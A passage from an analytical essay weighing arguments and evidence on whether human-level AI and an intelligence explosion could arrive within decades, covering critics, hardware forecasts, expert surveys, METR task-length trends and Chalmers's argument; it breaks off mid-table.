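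Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and become unreliable on cases that differ from it. He attributes this to their lack of explicit symbols and rules, like those that let a person who understands addition add any two numbers. He proposes combining neural networks with older symbolic programming. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong if it predicted that performance would soon stop improving, because benchmark results kept rising. It was more accurate if it meant that neural networks would need help from symbolic tools, since developers now routinely connect language models to calculators, search engines and programs that run code. But that second reading gives no reason to expect AI companies to fail, because they are already adopting part of what he proposes.

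Both men think that human-level AI needs further ideas, not that it is impossible, so their doubt is mainly about when it will come. That doubt is reassuring only if the ideas are slow to arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains some evidence that they might be. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade nearly all of them have worked with one design, the transformer, despite its known limitations. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more difficulty breaking through in fields that publish more papers, and AI researchers now publish an enormous number. However, the industry has far more money and people to search for new ideas than it had when neural networks were out of fashion.

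Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as a physicist, goes further in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Wood's furious review, *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), Becker thinks superintelligence would require a complete understanding of the human brain and a minutely detailed copy of it. Scientists are a long way from either, and single neurons may do far more computing than the simple sums that early models assumed. Wood replies that developers now produce AI systems with impressive abilities by training them, without understanding or copying a brain. This reply seems decisive against the claim as Wood reports it, but Wood isn't a neutral guide to the book.

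Becker also points out that exponential trends such as Moore's law slow down and stop. Wood answers that the shape of the curve doesn't matter, only whether progress reaches the point at which AIs can improve the design of further AIs. He lists ways progress could continue, including specialized chips, artificial training data and new designs. His list shows that AI hasn't reached its limit, but not that any of these methods would produce AGI, and the shape of the curve does matter for predicting the date. Becker's point weakens Kurzweil's prediction, because Kurzweil derives the date from the trend, but it hardly affects Wood's argument, which doesn't use the trend to set a date.

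Searle and Penrose raised older objections to thinking machines, but only Penrose's would limit what a machine can do. His objection depends on a power of human minds that nobody has demonstrated.

### Singularitarianism as a faith or an ideology

In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay in Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares the debate to a quarrel between two churches. His "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that our main duty today is to prevent it or make it benign. His "AItheists" believe that true AI is impossible because of limits on what computers can compute. Floridi thinks both are wrong. He considers true AI logically possible but utterly implausible, and says that reaching the top of a tree is not a small step towards the Moon. He also thinks that the fear of superintelligence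 appeals to comfortable people in rich societies, who forget the evils that actually oppress humanity.

Floridi describes Wood's position fairly accurately, apart from the talk of churches. He argues against it by doubting present methods, and that argument was stronger in 2016, when he could mock AI for achievements such as parking a car.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more detailed history in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements that they regard as one overlapping group: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. The rationalists here are the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the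 resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

The history of the word "singularitarian" supports part of this. An Extropian coined it, Yudkowsky looked for recruits on the Extropians' mailing list, and both he and Bostrom have called themselves transhumanists. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

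Money and influence also connect the movements. Musk, who owns an AI company, said a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill closely matched his own philosophy. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy administrators have tried to recover about $5 million that they allege went towards a hotel where longtermists, rationalists and effective altruists hold conferences.

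The comparison to religion rests on the story singularitarians tell, in which a great change will soon bring either paradise or destruction. Gebru likens the conflict between AI's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom to a "secular religion selling AGI enabled utopia and apocalypse". Yudkowsky's principle of Apotheosis supports her comparison. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi find similar thinking in current books and essays on AGI. They complain that the writers treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave only progress.

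Yudkowsky anticipated the charge that singularitarianism is a religion. Under his principle of Ultratechnology, the singularity had to be a natural event with a technological cause. This differs from religion because evidence can count against such an event. Vinge's prediction, for example, will be wrong if no greater-than-human intelligence exists by the end of 2030. People can still hold a testable belief in a religious spirit and move the date each time it passes. That would be a reason to distrust them, but not to think that the event can't happen.

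Critics of the acronym TESCREAL object that it joins groups with incompatible aims. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who are left-wing transhumanists, called it a conspiracy theory. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist, although the acronym groups him with them. It also covers both e/acc and MIRI, which wants governments to stop the work that e/acc wants to speed up. Gebru and Torres reply that both sides use imagined futures to justify unlimited research and deregulation. That was true of Yudkowsky in 2000, and it is a reasonable suspicion about companies that warn of AGI while racing to build it, but it is false of MIRI now.

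Wood accepts much of the criticism. He gives "three cheers" to Becker's account of technology billionaires who overrate their own abilities, have naive ideas about settling other planets and disregard their critics with great moral certainty. He admits that several of Kurzweil's predictions have failed and that some singularitarians are casual about present harms, including greenhouse gas emissions. He assigns these faults to what he calls the Singularity Shadow, and he thinks Becker has mistaken the shadow for the whole subject. According to Wood, Becker sets aside Bostrom's arguments about AI because of Bostrom's remarks about race, and Musk's because Musk is naive about Mars.

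If Becker does argue this way, Wood is right to object, since a person can be wrong or offensive about one subject and right about another. Wood also accuses Becker of treating uncertainty as safety, as some people do when they argue against acting on climate change. The comparison is logically fair, because not knowing where a dangerous threshold lies is no reason to relax. But the evidence is not comparable, because scientists have measured global warming for decades and understand its physical cause, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

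Both sides say their opponents believe what they want to believe. Wood attributes the good reviews of Becker's book to a "psychological hunger" to despise the very rich. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Some people surely do want to escape death, and others want to be told that nothing terrible is coming, but these motives can't settle whether AGI is feasible.

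The origins of a belief affect how much weight an outsider should give to experts' agreement on it. Agreement among twenty people is much stronger evidence if they reached their conclusion separately than if they read the same mailing list, attended the same conferences and took money from the same donors. The history that Gebru and Torres tell is a good reason to discount some of the consensus among people who have worried about superintelligence for decades. It is a weaker reason to discount the views of someone like Hinton, who began to worry late, after a career building neural networks.

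The critique is strongest on whose harms get attention. Gebru and Torres argue that a focus on extinction and utopia distracts people from biased algorithms, environmental damage and harm to minorities. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives can make almost any present injury look small, which is also how Wood's "singularity preoccupation" works. The critics still have to show that this distraction is real, because concern about distant risks might instead lead governments to regulate an industry they would otherwise have left alone.

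Narayanan and Kapoor give a more concrete reason to think that the two concerns can conflict. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that defending against superintelligence means putting AI under the control of a few companies or governments, which would worsen inequality, surveillance and abuse of power if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They acknowledge that making powerful AI widely available, which would help against those harms, could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls. A government choosing between these policies needs some idea of how likely such a system is and how soon it could come, and the history of the people who fear it doesn't provide that.

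## Could human-level AI arrive within a few decades?

People have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, by reasoning about breakthroughs nobody can foresee, by polling experts, and by extending trends in what AI systems can do. They define "human-level" differently. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a computer that can pass for a human in conversation, while recent surveys are about machines that outdo people at every task. Small changes in the definition can change the estimated date by decades.

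### Comparing computers with brains

The hardware argument needs an estimate of the brain's computing power and a forecast of how fast computers will get cheaper. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons as follows:

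1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

The best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few trillion calculations per second. Moravec thought AI would not arrive until computers were cheaper, because nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

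The step from the retina to the brain is doubtful because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his figure changed. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got a trillion a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

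His predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. By the late 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he was predicting a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In his last revision, he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, but computing costs had started to fall faster, so he predicted that a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough by about 2030.

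Vinge relied on the same kind of comparison and reported wide disagreement about the brain's computing power. At a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain. Most agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years away from matching it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

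This disagreement matters less if computers keep improving at a steady rate. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, it grows by a factor of a thousand in about 15 years and ten billion in about 50. Even an enormous error about the brain's computing power would then move the date by decades, not centuries. But Vinge thought that if neurons were as powerful as the pessimists supposed, the doubling might stop before computers caught up. In that case, he thought, engineers might be unable to automate the design work that further progress required, and there might never be a singularity. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

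Kurzweil gave the most detailed version of the argument and set out its mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that the computing power a given sum buys is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing is also growing exponentially, which makes the rate of growth itself grow exponentially. This matches his data, in which computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

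Ray Kurzweil estimated that simulating what each region of the human brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron would take about 10¹⁹. He fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers that gives the year in which $1,000 buys each amount of computing power. He doesn't state the year for 10¹⁹, but it follows from his formula.

| Calculations per second | What Kurzweil compares it with | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
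|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | One brain, imitated region by region | About 2023 |
| 10¹⁹ | One brain, simulated neuron by neuron | About 2031 |
| 10²⁶ | Ten billion brains | About 2049 |

Dating the singularity to 2045 takes a further step, which AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). On Kurzweil's figures, the computers the world produces in one year in the early 2030s will have about as much computing power as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, a year's production will have a billion times as much. He places the singularity then because he doesn't think the earlier change will be profound enough. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. Someone who thought that merely equalling humanity would be disruptive could use the same curve to get a date in the early 2030s.

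Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In his Edge talk *The Singularity*, he said that most observers accepted his hardware forecast but that his software forecast was more controversial. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. As AI Impacts points out, this suggests that software will improve quickly in some sense, but he never converts it into years. Capable AI has since come mostly from training, not from studying the brain, so his date of 2029 might still turn out to be right, but hardly for the reason he gave. Kurzweil has kept both dates, and the publisher of his 2024 sequel advertises AI that exceeds human intelligence by the end of this decade and a singularity by 2045.

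Wood gives dates like 2045 as his main example of timescale determinism. In Transpolitica's chapter on the singularity shadow, he compares confidence in such dates to the faith of the Bible scholars who calculated that the rapture would come in 1843. He has four objections to dating AGI from hardware:

- Moore's law may not last, and transistors have recently been shrinking more slowly. This would delay AGI if hardware is what holds it back.
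- The forecast ignores software. The wrong program would fail on any computer, and a good enough one might reach AGI on less hardware than the forecast assumes, so the error could go either way.
- Wars, pandemics, revolutions, economic collapse or runaway climate change could set society back. Kurzweil's appendix has a partial answer, which is that the economy "snaps back" to its old trend after recessions, even after the Great Depression. But a war that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips would be a different kind of setback.
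- A fixed date encourages fatalism in people who ought to be trying to influence how AGI arrives. This is a reason to be careful about publicizing such dates, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

The objection about software is the most damaging. Moravec reports that by the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, the speed he had estimated in the 1980s for a whole brain. He adds that robotics researchers couldn't use them. But nobody at the time knew what program would have turned such a machine into a mind. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had argued that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

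The hardware argument removes one reason for thinking human-level AI must be very distant. If any of these estimates of the brain's computing power is roughly right, computers don't need centuries of improvement to match it. But we can't use the argument to predict when anyone will know how to build human-level AI with those computers.

### What uncertainty can and cannot show

Wood's own case for taking early dates seriously depends on how little people know about the remaining work. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* compares AI research to a road journey at a steady speed, with a swamp of unknown stickiness somewhere ahead. Suppose researchers agreed on seven human abilities that AI still lacked, and somebody had a promising idea for one of them. The idea might fail because the ability was harder to produce than it looked. It might work and leave six to go. Or it might also supply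 several of the others, because the seven were less independent than people had thought. Wood considers all three outcomes credible, so he thinks nobody can confidently predict how long the whole list will take.

People disagree about which abilities will remain difficult for AI. In 2021 the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee named creativity, empathy and dexterity as abilities that AI would probably still struggle with in 2041. Wood disputed all three in 2022, pointing to programs that generate pictures, software that responds to people's emotions, and robots that practise in simulated environments.

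Wood's historical examples are Lord Kelvin's dismissal of the aeroplane a few years before it succeeded, and Christopher Columbus's voyage. Columbus believed that Japan was about 3,700 kilometres west of the Canary Islands. The learned advisers who rejected his plan correctly put it closer to 20,000. But five weeks after leaving the Canaries, his crew sighted land, because a continent unknown to him and his critics was in the way. Wood accepts that critics who doubt that present methods will lead to AGI are "very likely correct". He thinks researchers might still stumble on what he calls an "Artificial Unexpected Intelligence", which would not be AGI but might greatly shorten the route to it.

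The comparison with Columbus is stronger than it first appears, because it doesn't require the enthusiasts to be right about anything. Language models may be an example. In 2022 Wood listed them fourth among fifteen ways in which AI might improve, and said that GPT-3 lacked "any genuine understanding". Language models have since changed what people expect of AI far more than most of the other items on his list. But Wood chose Columbus, like Kelvin, because of how the story turned out, and many explorers have searched for land that didn't exist.

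Wood also argues from the number of ideas available. His fifteen items become sixteen when he counts older expert systems and neural networks separately, and he notes that these can combine in 120 pairs. He says combinations of three would bring the number to over five thousand, but the correct figure for three out of sixteen is 560. Most combinations may be worthless, as he admits, and this matters more than the arithmetic. Having many untested ideas is a reason to expect some progress but is little help in predicting how much.

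Wood concludes that it is a mistake to insist that AGI can't arrive before 2030, or that it must have arrived by some date such as 2065. Transpolitica's *Ten essential observations* adds that a breakthrough can follow a long period of disappointing progress, so slow progress now would not justify ruling out early dates. This seems reasonable, and it is a good answer to anyone who refuses to prepare because they are certain AGI is a century away. But an outcome that nobody can rule out might have a probability of 1% or 60%, and nobody knows enough to rule out AGI arriving in 2200 either.

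Wood's estimates, about 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, must therefore have another basis. A 10% chance over the eight years from 2022 to 2030 is about 1.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be only about 31%. To reach 50%, the yearly chance has to rise to about 2.9% after 2030. Wood may well be right that AGI will become more likely each year as knowledge and investment build up, but the examples of Kelvin and Columbus give no reason to choose 50% over 31%.

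### How earlier predictions turned out

In 1965, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not ended, though most of it has passed without the event he predicted. He gave exact years because someone who always says "within thirty years" is never clearly mistaken, and the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

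Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target because he thought AI had to be ready by then to arrive before more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology. He writes in *The Plan to Singularity* that 2010 is "not the most likely date" for the singularity. His mistake was partly about how fast those other technologies would develop. He was also far too optimistic in thinking that volunteer programmers and a new AI industry could together build a self-improving AI within about ten years.

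These cases suggest that people who are excited about AI tend to expect it too soon. They can't show how often such predictions fail, because people remember the ones that were early, famous or wrong. They are also better evidence about the forecasters than about AGI. An event that happens only once will be preceded by failed predictions whether it comes next year or in five hundred years. In 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a list of failed predictions of flight would have been a good reason to distrust the next inventor, but weak evidence that flight was far away.

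Sceptical predictions also have a mixed record. Kelvin's prediction failed within a few years, and several abilities that people in the early 2020s described as beyond AI now look like poor examples. It is reasonable to give wide date ranges and to be suspicious of anyone, on either side, who gives a precise date without saying what would change it.

### What experts expect

AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports on the latest round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organizers removed people they had invited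 by mistake.

The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers say in which year they think the chance of this reaches 50%. Their combined answer has come closer in every round:

| Year of the survey | Year in which the chance reaches 50% | Years away at the time |
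|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The predicted dates have been getting earlier, whereas Platt complained that AGI always stays thirty years away. If the dates had moved at random, some rounds would probably have made them later, so the consistent shift toward earlier dates suggests that researchers have been slow to take in their own field's progress. A survey taken today might well produce a date earlier than 2042.

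AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than their equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. The two answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption of new technology can't explain the gap either, since the definition requires only that people could build the machines, not that anyone would use them. Portfolio reports that the survey's organizers aren't sure why the difference is so large.

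*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding dates are 2037 and 2116. Both questions assume that science continues without disruption, so the dates don't account for the wars and collapses that Wood worries about.

Quoting only the earlier date means choosing the answer to one of two nearly equivalent questions. Researchers may think of tasks they have seen AI improve at when they hear "task", and of actual nurses and builders when they hear "occupation". If so, neither answer is clearly more thoughtful. But the later date has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098.

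The dates depend on statistical choices too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three points, each a year with a probability attached. Analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each researcher's points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers give the years 2030, 2045 and 2150, the middle answer is 2045 but the average is 2075, because the one late answer raises the average by decades.

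*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that people who choose a career in AI may be more optimistic about it than others. The 2024 survey probably also has the opposite problem. Its organizers think it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to survey. Researchers at these companies know the most about the newest systems, but they also have the most money at stake.

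The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026, much more recent than those in the AI Impacts survey. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

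The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two sets of numbers gives a rough chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers, but they put the panel somewhat later than Wood's 50% by 2050, under a stricter definition than his.

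The institute also asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, a "technology of the century", a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of human beings, the category closest to a singularity. Superforecasters gave this last category 8.5%. Both groups' forecasts had moved up the scale since they first answered in the summer of 2025. An 11% chance is far from a confident prediction, but it is high for an event of that size within fourteen years.

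A smaller and weaker poll produced much earlier estimates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. It wouldn't have to beat the best professionals in every occupation, or be cheap. More than half of the respondents also thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to what LeCun and Marcus say. With so few respondents, the percentages are only rough, but the poll shows how much earlier the estimates are when the definition is easier to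 meet.

| Forecast | When people gave it | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | People could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that affordable AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
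| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so |
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches well-trained people across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
| Wood, for Transpolitica | 2022 | AGI | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 |

Apart from the answer about occupations, all of these allow for human-level AI within a few decades, and most imply about even odds of it by mid-century. This agreement among experts is strong evidence that the possibility is taken seriously beyond a fringe group, though not for any particular year, since experts have been wrong before and share much of the same information.

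### What the measured trends add

Surveys record opinions, and it would be better to measure progress directly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, does this by giving models software tasks and timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An eight-hour horizon means that the model can complete, at that rate, tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself runs.

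The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict this measure. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, nearly all the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

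The experts also gave a model an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. METR's measurements doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months, so the increase would take less than ten months at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply or they hadn't fully recognized how fast it was. A single new model is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, since progress can come in jumps, but it fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers have moved their predicted dates earlier.

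The same method gives a date for much longer tasks. METR estimated that Mythos could complete tasks of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching that length would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, more doublings. This takes about 14 months at four months per doubling and about 24 months at seven. If the trend continues from May 2026, a model would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028.

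At an 80% success rate, the starting point is 3.1 hours and the same goal is about 5.7 doublings away. That would take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower, which moves the date to between spring 2028 and autumn 2029. Requiring more reliable work therefore delays the result by up to a year and a half.

None of these is a date for AGI. The starting point is a lower limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. All the tasks involve software, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer. Even in software, length is only part of what makes a month's work difficult. A person who spends a month on a project gets to know the organization, notices that the instructions were wrong and persuades other people to change them, while a test needs a clear goal set in advance. Succeeding at only half of these projects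 would also not be reliable enough for an employee.

The trend could change. It might speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, or slow down if money, chips or ideas run short. Kurzweil's critics made this point about Moore's law, and it applies equally to a curve with only a few years of data. Still, if the trend continues, month-long software tasks are not far off. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away needs to explain either why the trend will stop soon or why such tasks are a small part of what general intelligence requires. The second explanation is possible, but it gets harder to defend each time a task that people had thought difficult turns out not to be.

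AI may have produced a similar surprise in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. These famous problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, include the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof of it that an Anthropic researcher announced in November 2026 is correct, and if judges count it as the AI's work as well as his, the doubters badly underestimated AI. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which makes mathematics even less typical of human work than software is.

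The best evidence about ordinary jobs comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgements of AI's work from people experienced in those jobs. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at over 70%. The researchers found that AI mostly improves in a "rising tide" that lifts performance across many tasks at once, rather than in "crashing waves", where it suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks.

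This means that progress in software isn't an isolated case, and it makes a sudden jump in one field look less typical of AI than the headlines suggest. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to complete most text-based tasks with a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. A rough check gives a similar figure. The odds of success rose from about 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1 in fifteen months. At that growth rate, they would reach about 11:1 at the start of 2030, a success rate of about 92%.

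That would be a large change in office work, but AI would still fall well short of the stricter definitions of AGI. The tasks include only those a language model can attempt, which leaves out physical work and much face-to-face work. The standard is "minimally sufficient quality", which an employer might accept from a beginner, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires better work than a professional at the 90th percentile produces. The trend would have to steepen or continue for some time after 2030 before AI met that higher standard, and Mertens and colleagues' figures don't show how long that would take.

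## Would AI then quickly outstrip human ability?

A machine that matched people at every intellectual task would match them at AI research too, and a company could run many copies of it to design a better one. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes such an explosion from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Recursive self-improvement might bring important gains that fall well short of explosive growth. Whether growth becomes explosive depends mostly on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

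### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning its most careful form in 2010. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
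3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less about speed than most singularitarians. Each premise also assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop might prevent this.

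Chalmers argues for the step from AI to AI+ using the idea of an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the process to make their children geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy would be no smarter than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If human-level AI comes from anything like present methods, this step in the argument looks fairly sound.

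The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement produces a system more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations followed.

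Chalmers considers such diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped create the computer while the average person created nothing comparable.

The example is weak. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that it comes from one moment in the early history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is little evidence about a long series of improvements. It also depends on equating intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

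In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it. He also recounted a parody from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley, in which teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. A defender of Chalmers has to explain why designing AI is different. One plausible difference is that a designer can replace the machine's whole architecture and give it more hardware, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

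### When growth runs away

The proportionality thesis covers the size of each step but not how long it takes. Chalmers fills this gap by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Growth models cover both size and time.

If ability I grows at a rate proportional to its level, so that dI/dt = kI, it grows exponentially. It doubles at equal intervals and is finite at every date. If instead dI/dt = kI^(1+a), with a greater than zero, the percentage growth rate rises as ability rises, and ability that starts at I₀ becomes infinite at time 1/(akI₀^a). Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and it is the closest the subject comes to the original meaning of "singularity".

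The difference matters because exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that growth would take twenty years.

To find out which kind of growth to expect from AI, researchers use a quantity called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times that AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the amount of research done in a year is proportional to how good the software is. Then:

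1. For the software to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the AI does twice as much work in a year.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
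|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
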